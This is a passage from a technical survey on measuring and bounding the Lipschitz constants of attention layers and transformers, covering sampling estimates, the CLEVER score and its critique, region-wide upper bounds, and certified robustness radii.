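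Fourth-root growth describes the general trend of the points. Ten extracts per length are too few to show much about the most sensitive texts of that length, since ten independent inputs have a 40% chance of including one above the 95th percentile. The longest extracts also had only 100 tokens. Between 100 and 100,000 tokens, fourth-root growth would multiply the constant by 5.6 and square-root growth by 32, and we cannot determine from this experiment which is closer for long documents.

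### Searching for sensitive inputs

Gradient ascent moves the input towards higher sensitivity. After power iteration finds a direction $u$, let $w$ be $J(X)\,u$ rescaled to length 1. The local constant is then $w^\top J(X)\,u$, and its gradient with respect to $X$, with $u$ and $w$ held fixed, gives the direction in which to move the tokens. Computing this gradient requires a backward pass through the JVP. After each step, the program shortens any token longer than $R$.

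Luo and colleagues use gradient-based search to check the constants of activation functions, which are simple enough for it to work. Castin and colleagues got poor results with it on attention layers, and they attribute this to a highly non-convex landscape. The three-token example shows one way this can happen. At $x=5$ the derivative is about $10^{-11}$ and almost flat, so the search has almost no gradient to guide it to the peak at zero. From $x=0.2$ it would climb easily. It therefore makes sense to start from the most sensitive inputs in a dataset, or from inputs chosen on theoretical grounds.

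### Inputs built from an eigenvector

Castin and colleagues built their own inputs instead, by making every token a multiple of one vector. They choose a head and take a unit eigenvector $u$ of its query-key matrix $A$, so that $Au=\gamma u$ for a real number $\gamma$. If $x_i=c_iu$ and $x_j=c_ju$, the score of token $j$ for token $i$ is

$$x_i^\top A^\top x_j=\gamma\,c_i\,c_j .$$

The scores now depend only on ordinary numbers, and it is easy to make every token attend to the first one. If $\gamma$ is negative, set $x_1=Ru$ and all the others to $-Ru$. For each of the others, token 1 has the score $|\gamma|R^2$ and every other token has $-|\gamma|R^2$. The weight on token 1 is therefore

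$$p=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2|\gamma|R^2}} .$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, the other tokens go to $\tfrac12Ru$. Token 1 still has the highest score, but the gap shrinks to $\gamma R^2/4$, an eighth of the gap in the negative case. Castin and colleagues therefore use the negative eigenvalue furthest from zero unless the largest positive one is at least eight times its size.

Now let token 1 move along $u$, and take $V=I$. In the negative case, each of the other $n-1$ outputs moves at the rate

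$$p+2p(1-p)\,|\gamma|R^2 .$$

The $p$ comes from the value term of the Jacobian and the rest from the key term. All these outputs move together, so the local constant is at least $\sqrt{n-1}$ times this rate. For 101 tokens, the formula gives:

| $\lvert\gamma\rvert R^2$ | Weight on token 1 | Local constant at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 12.7 |
| 2.3 | 0.50 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 10.4 |
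| 10 | 1.000 | 10.0 |

At a small radius, the 100 copies outweigh token 1 and little happens. Once the radius is large, token 1 gets all the attention, the weights stop changing, and the value settles at $\sqrt{100}=10$. The corresponding factor in pretrained BERT and GPT-2 is roughly 100 to 1,000, far into the range where the weights no longer change.

On real layers, the derivation covers only the chosen head and ignores the value and output matrices. The measurements still grew as the square root of the sequence length. In BERT, this happened at radii close to the token norms of real text ($R=15.5$ and $21.5$). In the freshly initialised GPT-2, it happened at $R=100$, and growth was slower at smaller radii. GPT-2's normalised tokens have a norm of at most 27.7, so the layer never receives the inputs measured at $R=100$.

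The constructed inputs also have local constants far below the largest in the ball. In an earlier example, one token sits at zero and the others are split evenly between $+Ru$ and $-Ru$. With 101 tokens, $V=I$ and $|\gamma|R^2=100$, that input has a local constant of at least 99, while the construction above has about 10. Castin and colleagues say that their inputs do not maximise the local constant. The inputs are sufficient for their purpose, which is to show that growth with the square root of the length does occur.

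### CLEVER: extrapolating from a sample

None of the summaries so far exceeds the largest value found. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how much higher the true maximum is. Their score, CLEVER, applies to classifiers and starts from the margin function $g(x)$, the score of the predicted class minus that of another class. Because $g$ has a single output, its Jacobian has one row, and one backward pass gives the local constant without power iteration.

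The method draws random points from a ball of radius $R$ around an image (here $R$ is a distance between images and not a token radius). It computes the length of the gradient of $g$ at each point, in 500 batches of 1,024, and keeps the largest length from each batch. According to a theorem of extreme-value theory, the distribution of such maxima, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of curves as the batches grow, if it settles down at all. Gradient lengths in the ball have an upper limit, so Weng and colleagues fit the family with a finite endpoint, the reverse Weibull distribution:

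$$G(y)=\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\}\quad\text{for } y<a .$$

The fitted endpoint $a$ estimates the Lipschitz constant on the ball. The CLEVER score is $g(x_0)/a$ at the original image $x_0$, or $R$ if that is smaller. It estimates a distance within which no change can turn the prediction into the other class. The endpoint can't be lower than the largest gradient in the sample, but it may be above or below the true maximum. It therefore lacks the only guarantee that the sample maximum has, which is that it is a lower bound on the constant.

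Weng and colleagues report that a standard goodness-of-fit test accepted the fit for nearly every image. This is weak evidence, because the test used the same data as the fit, which makes acceptance more likely, and it can check the curve only where there are samples. In high dimensions, almost all random samples from a ball lie near its surface. An ImageNet picture in their experiments has 150,528 values, and in a ball of radius 5 with that many dimensions, practically every random point is more than 4.99 from the centre. The average Euclidean scores for the ImageNet networks were between 0.13 and 0.62, so practically none of the samples were near those distances.

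A comparison with real attacks is more informative, because a successful attack proves that the safe distance is smaller than the change it made. With Euclidean distances, the score was larger than the change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 15% to 25% of images on the Inception-v3 network, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% on two other ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues note that the gaps on Inception-v3 were fairly small. On one smaller CIFAR network, the average score for the easiest target class was 0.599, more than twice the attack's average change of 0.262.

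### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of a fixed number of levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. The network is about as easy to fool as before, but the rounding makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore can't distinguish it from a constant function and gives it the highest possible score. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding attacks even though the attacks exist.

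A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with steep ramps, which make the constant finite. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that a random point lands on one falls towards zero. But with 512,000 samples and an image of 3,072 values, there is an even chance that no sample lands on a ramp only if the ramps take up about 0.4 billionths of each step.

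Goodfellow's other argument does not need such a contrived function. Computers round, so every function they evaluate changes in steps at a fine enough scale. A saturated unit can have a gradient that rounds to exactly zero, which gives the user a good score and no warning. Attention can saturate in the same way. If one token's attention score exceeds the others by 200, the other weights are too small to represent as 32-bit numbers, and the computed query and key terms of the Jacobian are exactly zero. Those zeros are accurate at that input, but a larger change to the tokens could close the gap and shift attention to another token.

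Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they use the class scores before the final softmax, which avoids saturation there, and that random sampling tends to escape small regions with masked gradients. They also intend CLEVER for designers who know what is in the network and can treat the staircase as the identity function in the backward pass, since rounding barely changes the image. They tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. With the runner-up class as the target, masking no longer raised the average score, which was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with colours cut to 3 bits per channel and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

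The reply works only for masking that the user knows about, because someone has to find the layer responsible first. Even then, the score describes a smoother stand-in for the real network, and it is still an estimate rather than a bound. The same paper adds a version of CLEVER that uses second derivatives and finds the largest curvature at each sampled point by power iteration. On a small CIFAR network, its scores were higher than the original ones for 82% of images with one choice of target class and for 24% with another. This version also extrapolates from a sample, so the same objection applies to it.

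CLEVER is still used as an estimate. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for testing models, includes CLEVER among the library's metrics and notes that the score cannot exceed the sampling radius. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it. The paper reports that researchers still usually confirmed suspected masking by designing a stronger attack by hand, which is slow. Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey describes CLEVER as scalable and often tight in practice, but without a formal certificate.

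### What to report

Published estimates use such different methods that a number is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, compute what they call a simulated Lipschitz constant for whole networks. They take 10 random inputs, move each a short distance in 10 random directions, and report the largest ratio of output change to input change.

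An input to their transformer has about a million numbers. In that many dimensions, a random direction gives a ratio close to the root-mean-square of the singular values rather than the largest one. If one singular value is 100 and a million others are 1, nearly every random direction gives about 1.005. Qi and colleagues note that the result varies little between random seeds, but this is expected in high dimensions and does not show how close the result is to the maximum. Their figures may still show how average sensitivity changes with depth, but they can be far below the Lipschitz constant.

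| | Castin and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | One attention layer, all heads | Velocity field of an image generator | Whole untrained network |
| Inputs | 500 text extracts per batch | 13 points on each path | 10 random inputs |
| Directions | Power iteration until convergence | 3 rounds of power iteration | 10 random directions |
| Summary | Plot of every value | 95th percentile | Maximum |

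A useful report specifies the map, including whether it contains the residual connection and normalisation, and the set of inputs, with their lengths and token sizes. It also gives the norm, the number format, and the number of inputs, rounds and random starts. For finite differences, it includes the step size. Qi and colleagues describe their step as small but print its scale as $10^7$. They probably mean $10^{-7}$, which is close to the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

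The estimates vary for two reasons, which should be reported separately. Differences between inputs show how much the layer's sensitivity varies, and it is reasonable to report at least the median and maximum across inputs. Differences between random starts at the same input show that power iteration has not converged. If time is short, a few iterations at every input can identify the inputs with the highest estimates, and longer runs from several starts can then refine those estimates. A few inputs with low estimates should also get long runs, in case the short runs missed a sensitive direction.

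It also helps to publish the input $X$ that gave the maximum, together with the final direction $u$. Anyone with the model can then confirm the lower bound with a single JVP.

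## Upper bounds that hold over a region of inputs

Sampling more inputs can only raise a lower bound, so a guarantee for a whole region requires a proof. For one attention head, the proof starts from the value, query and key terms of the derivative. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so it is enough to bound the value matrix $V$, the query-key matrix $A$, the tokens, the attention matrix $P$ and the softmax step that turns scores into weights.

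### How strongly softmax reacts

If softmax returns the weights $p=(p_1,\dots,p_n)$, its Jacobian is $M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. For any change $v$ in the scores,

$$v^\top M(p)\,v=\sum_i p_iv_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_iv_i\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the numbers $v_i$ under the weights $p$. Since $M(p)$ is symmetric and a variance is never negative, the spectral norm of $M(p)$ is the largest variance that a vector $v$ of length 1 can have.

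Numbers in an interval of width $w$ have variance at most $w^2/4$, because none of them is further than $w/2$ from the midpoint. The largest and smallest entries of a vector of length 1 differ by at most $\sqrt2$. The variance is therefore at most $2/4$, and

$$\lVert M(p)\rVert_2\le\tfrac12 .$$

Two equal weights reach this value. Their Jacobian has entries $\tfrac14$ on the diagonal and $-\tfrac14$ off it, so its norm is $\tfrac12$. Alpay and colleagues give the same proof but print the entries as $\pm\tfrac12$, which would make the norm 1.

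*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is $\tfrac12$ in every $p$-norm, and tests how tight this bound is on attention in a vision transformer, GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B. With three or more tokens, softmax's local Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm approaches $\tfrac12$ but never reaches it, because softmax gives every token a positive weight.

### A bound at one input

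Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $\mu$ be the largest value of $\lVert M(P_i)\rVert_2$ over the rows $P_i$ of the attention matrix. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* proves that the Jacobian of one head satisfies

$$\lVert J\rVert_2\le\lVert V\rVert_2\left(\lVert P\rVert_2+2\,\lVert X\rVert_2^2\,\lVert A\rVert_2\,\mu\right).$$

The value term mixes the tokens with $P$ and then applies $V$, so its norm is $\lVert P\rVert_2\lVert V\rVert_2$. The query term multiplies the movement of token $i$ by $VX^\top M(P_i)XA$, whose norm is at most $\lVert V\rVert_2\lVert X\rVert_2^2\lVert A\rVert_2\,\mu$. In the key term, the movements of all tokens change the $n$-by-$n$ matrix of scores by at most $\lVert X\rVert_2\lVert A\rVert_2$ per unit of movement. Softmax multiplies this bound by $\mu$, and $VX^\top$ multiplies it by $\lVert V\rVert_2\lVert X\rVert_2$. The key term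 therefore has the same bound as the query term, which gives the factor 2.

For the two tokens 1 and 0 with $A=V=1$, the quantities in the bound are $\lVert P\rVert_2=1.03$, $\lVert X\rVert_2=1$ and $\mu=0.5$. The bound is 2.03, while the true local constant is 1.303.

Part of this excess is easy to remove. Adding the same amount to all of a token's scores does not change its weights, so $M(P_i)$ maps the all-ones vector to zero. We can therefore replace $X$ with the centred matrix $X_c$, which has the average token subtracted from every row, wherever $X$ appears next to $M(P_i)$. Then $2\lVert X\rVert_2^2$ becomes $\lVert X_c\rVert_2(\lVert X_c\rVert_2+\lVert X\rVert_2)$, and the bound in the example drops to 1.63. The gain can be much larger. For 100 identical tokens of length 10 with $A=V=I$, the original formula gives 201 and the centred one gives 1, which is exact.

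### The two largest weights

Computing $\mu$ exactly requires the norm of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix for every token. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* replaces each norm with a formula that uses only the token's two largest weights, $p_1\ge p_2$:

$$p_2\le\lVert M(p)\rVert_2\le p_1(1-p_1+p_2).$$

To prove the upper limit, let $\alpha$ be the largest eigenvalue of $M(p)$, $y$ its eigenvector and $\bar y=\sum_j p_jy_j$. Row $i$ of the equation $M(p)y=\alpha y$ is $(p_i-\alpha)\,y_i=p_i\,\bar y$. By a standard result on eigenvalues, $\alpha$ lies between $p_2$ and $p_1$. If we choose the sign of $y$ so that $\bar y\ge0$, then $y_1$ is positive and every other entry is negative or zero. The entries of $y$ sum to zero, so the others add up to $-y_1$, and none has a weight above $p_2$. Hence $\bar y\ge(p_1-p_2)\,y_1$, and the first row gives $\alpha=p_1(1-\bar y/y_1)\le p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$.

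For the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the formula gives 0.38 and the exact norm is 0.37. With 100 tokens that all have the same attention pattern, the two factors that depend on $P$ are:

| Attention of every token | Formula for $\mu$ | $\lVert P\rVert_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on all tokens | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Half on token 1, the rest spread evenly | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Half on token 1, half on token 2 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
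| 0.99 on token 1, the rest spread evenly | 0.01 | 9.9 |

$\mu$ is small when attention is near-uniform, because a score change of length 1 is spread over many tokens, each with little weight to gain or lose. It is also small when attention is near-one-hot, with almost all the weight on one token, because a small change in the scores moves very little weight away from that token. Softmax is most sensitive when two tokens split all the attention equally.

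The bound does not show that the local constant must be small when all tokens attend to the same one or when attention is uniform, although *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* concludes that it must be in both cases. In the first case, $\mu$ is close to zero but $\lVert P\rVert_2$ is close to $\sqrt n$. In the second, $\mu$ is $1/n$ but $\lVert X\rVert_2^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$, so the length $n$ cancels.

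### Covering a neighbourhood

All of this holds at the input $X$ only. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* remarks that a bound for a neighbourhood follows from continuity, but continuity alone does not tell us how much to add. Suppose the input moves by at most $\delta$ in Frobenius norm. Then $\lVert X\rVert_2$ grows by at most $\delta$, and the table of scores changes by at most

$$\eta=\lVert A\rVert_2\left(2\lVert X\rVert_2\,\delta+\delta^2\right).$$

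Since softmax has constant $\tfrac12$, $P$ changes by at most $\eta/2$. Within a row, the changes in any two scores differ by at most $\sqrt2\,\eta$, so no weight grows by more than a factor $e^{\sqrt2\eta}$, and neither does any variance under those weights. The Lipschitz constant on the whole neighbourhood is therefore at most

$$\lVert V\rVert_2\left(\lVert P\rVert_2+\tfrac{\eta}{2}+2\left(\lVert X\rVert_2+\delta\right)^2\lVert A\rVert_2\,\min\!\left(\tfrac12,\;e^{\sqrt2\eta}\mu\right)\right).$$

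In the two-token example, $\delta=0.1$ raises the bound from 2.03 to 2.34. For larger inputs, a small $\mu$ stops helping at a much smaller $\delta$. With $\lVert A\rVert_2=1$ and $\lVert X\rVert_2=50$, the exponential factor is 4 at $\delta=0.01$ and about 1,200 at $\delta=0.05$. At $\delta=0.05$ the minimum is usually $\tfrac12$, so the attention pattern at the original input no longer tightens the bound.

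### All tokens within radius $R$

Castin and colleagues bound the constant on a much larger region, the set of all sequences of $n$ tokens in which no token is longer than $R$:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert_2\left(\lVert A\rVert_2^2R^4(4n+1)+n\right)^{1/2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that points in a ball of radius $R$ have variance at most $R^2$, whatever their weights. Let the tokens move by $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, with $\sum_j|\epsilon_j|^2=1$. Leaving out $V$, the value term of output $i$ is at most $(\sum_jP_{ij}|\epsilon_j|^2)^{1/2}$. The key term is at most $\lVert A\rVert_2R^2$ times the same quantity, and the query term is at most $\lVert A\rVert_2R^2|\epsilon_i|$. Squaring each bound and summing over all outputs gives at most $n$ for the values, $\lVert A\rVert_2^2R^4n$ for the keys and $\lVert A\rVert_2^2R^4$ for the queries. Combining the three with the inequality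 $(a+b+c)^2\le3(a^2+b^2+c^2)$ gives the factor $\sqrt3$.

These steps lead to $n+1$, not $4n+1$, and the last line of the published proof also has $n+1$. The theorem for masked attention has $n+1$ too, and its proof is the same except that the sums stop at $j=i$. The bound with $4n+1$ is valid but up to twice as large as necessary, and Luo and colleagues repeat it in their survey.

Adding the norms of the three terms directly, without squaring, gives a bound that is never larger than either version:

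$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\lVert V\rVert_2\left(\sqrt n+\lVert A\rVert_2R^2(\sqrt n+1)\right).$$

The $\sqrt n$ comes from the columns of $P$. In the sums over all outputs, $|\epsilon_j|^2$ is multiplied by the total attention token $j$ receives. If no token receives more than $c$ in total, $\sqrt c$ can replace $\sqrt n$. Uniform attention has $c=1$ at any length, but a bound for the whole region has to allow for inputs where one token receives all the attention, which gives $c=n$.

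Castin and colleagues also give a refinement for tokens that lie close together. It replaces $\lVert A\rVert_2R^2$ with $\rho r$, where $r$ is the largest distance between two tokens and $\rho$ is the largest length of any $Ax_i$. This is incorrect as stated, because the query term contains $A^\top x_j$, so $\rho$ must also bound the length of $A^\top x_j$. Otherwise, $\rho$ would be zero whenever $Ax_i=0$ for every token, even if the layer's output were sensitive to changes in the queries. The version for models with a query bias, such as BERT, also contains a mistake, since the norm of $K$ should be squared.

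### Growth that no bound can avoid

With $V=I$, the constant on the same region is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2\gamma R^2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the larger of $-\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}/8$, and $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest real eigenvalues of $A$. Castin and colleagues prove this with the eigenvector inputs from their experiments, in which one token draws the attention of all the others. Up to a length of $1+e^{2\gamma R^2}$ tokens, the expression is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. Even if the exponent is only 100, which is at the low end of what they found in BERT and GPT-2, this covers sequences of up to $10^{43}$ tokens. No valid bound for this region can therefore grow more slowly than the square root of the length.

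This lower bound does not contain the factor $R^2$, but an example with a near-tie in attention shows that $R^2$ and $\sqrt n$ can appear as a product in the local constant. Let $R=10$, and let $A$ and $V$ act as the identity on a plane. Put one token at $(7.5,\,6.6)$, a second at $(7.5,\,-6.6)$ and the other 98 at $(6.5,\,0)$. Each of the 98 places an attention weight of 0.47 on each of the first two tokens. If those two tokens, which are 13.2 apart, move horizontally in opposite directions, attention shifts from one to the other. All 98 outputs move together, and the local constant is at least 279. The sum of the three norms gives an upper bound of 1,110 for this region, so any bound that uses only $n$, $R$, $\lVert A\rVert_2$ and $\lVert V\rVert_2$ can improve on this upper bound by a factor of at most 4.

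Most inputs are far less sensitive than the worst case. Castin and colleagues prove that if we scale up all the tokens of a fixed sequence, the local constant eventually falls to at most about $\lVert V\rVert_2\sqrt n$, without the factor $R^2$, unless some token has an exact tie for its highest score. A randomly chosen sequence has no such tie. But at any finite radius, sequences close to a tie are also sensitive, and a bound for the region has to cover them.

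### The bounds on one set of numbers

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, published a looser bound, which they use to justify a training penalty for vision transformers. For inputs within Frobenius distance $\delta$ of $X_0$, it is

$$n(n+1)\left(\lVert X_0\rVert_F+\delta\right)^2\left(\lVert V\rVert_2\lVert Q\rVert_2\lVert K\rVert_2+\lVert V\rVert_2\right).$$

To compare it with the others, we use 100 tokens, $R=10$, a head of width 64, and $\lVert A\rVert_2=\lVert V\rVert_2=1$. Because $A$ includes a division by $\sqrt{64}=8$, the product $\lVert Q\rVert_2\lVert K\rVert_2$ is at least 8, and we set it to 8. A Frobenius ball of radius 100 around zero contains every sequence in the region.

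| Bound for the region | Value |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 909,000,000 |
| Bound at one input, with the worst $P$, $X$ and $\mu$ | 10,010 |
| Castin and colleagues, with $4n+1$ | 3,468 |
| *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, version for tokens within $R$ | 2,010 |
| Castin's proof, with $n+1$ | 1,741 |
| Sum of the three norms | 1,110 |
| Lower bound from the near-tie example | 279 |

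The paper's appendix gives the bound $\lVert V\rVert_2\sqrt n\,(1+2\lVert A\rVert_2R^2)$ for tokens within radius $R$. For long sequences, this is smaller than the bound with $n+1$ only if $\lVert A\rVert_2R^2$ is below about 0.45.

Several choices in the proof by Hu and colleagues make their bound so large. They bound the softmax norm by 1 instead of $\tfrac12$, drop the division by $\sqrt{64}$, and use the Frobenius norm of the whole sequence where the norm of a single token would suffice. They also sum the norms of all $n$ block rows of the Jacobian, although their lemma allows the square root of the sum of squares, which would make the result ten times smaller for 100 tokens.

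The proof multiplies the value term by the squared input size, which can make the bound too small when that size is below 1. For example, when all tokens are zero, the layer averages its inputs and applies $V$, so its local constant is $\lVert V\rVert_2$, but the formula tends to zero as $\delta$ shrinks. Token vectors in real models have large enough norms to avoid this problem. A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues say LayerNorm confines its outputs to the range from 0 to 1. Normalised tokens have negative entries and, with 768 numbers each, norms of about 27.7, so a calculation that relied on this range could greatly underestimate the input size.

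### Very long sequences

Since all these bounds grow with $n$, they become useless for extremely long inputs. Castin and colleagues therefore state an alternative that does not depend on length, based on calculations by Geshkovski and co-authors:

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\lVert V\rVert_2\left(1+3\lVert A\rVert_2R^2\right)e^{2\lVert A\rVert_2R^2}.$$

The length-free bound treats the sequence as a distribution of tokens in space, so it depends only on the proportion of tokens at each place. However, it grows exponentially with $\lVert A\rVert_2R^2$. If this product is 1 and $\lVert V\rVert_2=1$, the bound is 29.6, which is smaller than the sum of the three norms for sequences of more than about 200 tokens. If the product is 5, the length-free bound is smaller only beyond 3 billion tokens. If the product is 100, as in the table, the bound is about $10^{89}$.

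Castin and colleagues show that the true constant can also grow exponentially. At sequence lengths near $e^{2\gamma R^2}$, it is at least roughly $\tfrac12\gamma R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$. The inputs that reach this value have one token at one point and all the others at a second point.

### From one head to a whole network

Either of the two rules given earlier combines the bounds for a layer's heads into a bound for the layer. For 12 heads, each with a bound of 1,110 and an output matrix of norm 1, the smaller of the two results lies between 3,845 and 13,320. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that the heads partly cancel each other. Castin and colleagues leave a finer treatment to future work.

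After attention, each transformer block has a feed-forward layer, which multiplies every token by a matrix $W_1$, applies an activation function such as GELU, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_2$. The layer treats tokens separately, so its Lipschitz constant is the same for a sequence as for one token. With GELU, it is at most $1.13\,\lVert W_1\rVert_2\lVert W_2\rVert_2$, where 1.13 is the steepest slope of GELU according to Luo and colleagues. *LipsFormer* lists GELU among the functions with constant 1, which makes the bound more than 11% too small for every layer that uses GELU.

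If normalisation comes before both parts, with constant $\nu$ on the tokens that can reach it, a block has a constant of at most

$$(1+\nu L_{\text{att}})(1+\nu L_{\text{ff}}),$$

where $L_{\text{att}}$ and $L_{\text{ff}}$ are the bounds for the attention layer and the feed-forward layer.

Luo and colleagues give a more general rule for networks with skip connections, which sums the products of constants along every path from input to output. A model with 12 blocks has 24 residual connections, and therefore $2^{24}$ paths, nearly 17 million. Multiplying the bounds of successive blocks gives the same result with far less computation, because expanding the product gives one term for each path. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe the product as significantly tighter than the sum.

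The bound for the whole network is the product over all blocks. If every attention and feed-forward layer, including its normalisation, has the same constant $b$, the product over 12 blocks is $(1+b)^{24}$:

| Constant $b$ of each layer | 12 blocks | 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 97 |
| 1 | $1.7\times10^7$ | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |
| 10 | $9.8\times10^{24}$ | $9.7\times10^{49}$ |
| 1,000 | $1.0\times10^{72}$ | $1.0\times10^{144}$ |

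With the worst-case normalisation constant of 316, even layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 give a bound of about $10^{60}$ over 12 blocks. *LipsFormer* suggests that this growth with depth may explain why deeper networks are often less stable in training. However, the bound assumes the worst case in every layer at once, so it only limits what could happen.

Only the smallest values in the table are close to useful, and they require layers with constants well below 1. Ordinary training is not designed to produce such small constants, though some transformer designs enforce them.

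### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every network would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known fast method. Khromov and Singh (2023) give this result as their reason for working with bounds in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*.

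The difficulty already appears in two-layer ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit either passes its input through unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is a matrix norm. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is the largest of these norms over all patterns that some input can produce. With 50 units there can be $2^{50}$ patterns, about $10^{15}$.

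Max-cut, a well-known hard problem, fits this form exactly. It asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. For a connected graph, the corresponding network has one input for each edge and one ReLU unit for each point. Each input feeds into the unit at one end of its edge with weight 1 and into the unit at the other end with weight $-1$, and the output is the sum of all units. An edge's two contributions cancel when both of its units are on and are zero when both are off, so the output changes with that edge's input, with slope 1 or $-1$, only when exactly one of its units is on. The square of the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible number of such edges, which is the answer to max-cut. For a triangle this number is 2, so the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$.

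NP-hardness applies to computing the Lipschitz constant exactly for all networks. It does not rule out computing the constant exactly for a particular small network, or finding a good upper bound for many large ones.

### How far the bounds lie above the estimates

The softmax formula accounts for little of the gap on real models. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* compares $p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$ with the exact softmax norm in ViT-L, a large vision transformer, for selected heads and image patches across 1,000 ImageNet images. The ratio of the formula to the exact norm is always above 1, because the formula is an upper bound, but it stays close to 1.

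The same paper compares bounds for whole heads with exact local constants on ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, using CIFAR-100 images. It finds that its own bound at an input is closer to the exact values than the bounds of Castin and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues. Two features of the comparison favour the paper's bound. First, the model was trained with a penalty on the softmax formula, which lowers one of the factors in that bound. Second, the exact values are constants at single images, while the other two bounds cover whole regions. A region can contain inputs much more sensitive than any test image, so some of the excess of those two bounds over the exact values is not slack.

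Khromov and Singh measured the gap between lower and upper estimates for a whole network, ResNet50, an image classifier built from convolutions instead of attention. Their lower estimate, the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 ImageNet images, was about 40 orders of magnitude below their upper bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

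They also studied a vision transformer, using 50,000 images, but report only lower estimates because dot-product attention has no global constant to put into the product. Their study therefore provides no measured ratio for transformers, and the ResNet50 figure should not stand in for one. A finite product does exist for a vision transformer, though, because images and normalised tokens are bounded.

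Khromov and Singh argue that the true Lipschitz constant is much closer to the lower estimate than to the upper bound. For a classifier with two inputs, the largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8. They found a norm of 144.2 in a dense search of a million points, while the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms and computed the norm at a million mixtures of them. These norms were higher than those for ordinary images, but by less than a factor of 2.

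This is good evidence about images and blends of images, but weaker evidence about the most sensitive input in a region. Blending two photographs does not search for sensitive inputs, and a million points that fill a square densely are very sparse among images with 150,528 values. Attention calls for particular caution because the most sensitive inputs can lie near tied attention scores, which ordinary data rarely produces.

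## Turning a bound into a certificate for a prediction

The safety of a prediction depends on both the Lipschitz bound and how far the predicted class's score is ahead of the others. A class that leads by 5 can stay ahead under a much larger change in the scores than one that leads by 0.1. Dividing the lead by the right constant gives a distance within which no input change can alter the prediction.

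### The margin theorem

Let $F$ compute one score per class from an input $x$, and let $c$ be the class with the highest score. Suppose $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, with Euclidean norms for both inputs and scores. The lead of $c$ over another class $j$ is $F_c(x)-F_j(x)$. This is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position $c$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length $\sqrt2$. When the input changes by $\delta$, the score vector moves by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the lead changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\lVert\delta\rVert$. Class $c$ therefore stays ahead of every other class if

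$$\lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{F_c(x)-\max_{j\neq c}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The numerator is the margin, and the right-hand side is the certified radius. A margin of 2 and $L=10$ give a radius of 0.141. The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls and a rival score rises by the same amount. Leaving the factor out makes the radius 41% too large.

Brau and colleagues state the theorem for any $p$-norm, replacing $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For the maximum norm the factor is 2, because every score can move by the full amount at once. They also include changes of exactly the certified length, which makes the theorem slightly too strong, because two classes can tie at that length. Once $L$ is known, certifying a prediction takes only one forward pass to compute the scores.

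Bounding each difference of scores directly often gives a larger radius. If $F_c-F_j$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_{cj}$, the radius is the smallest value of $(F_c(x)-F_j(x))/L_{cj}$ over all other classes $j$, with no factor of $\sqrt2$. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute such constants for ReLU networks. They multiply the product of the earlier layers' norms by the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. Suppose these rows are $(10,0)$ and $(10,1)$. The matrix has norm 14.2, and multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives 20.0, but the distance between the rows is 1, so bounding the difference directly gives a radius 20 times as large.

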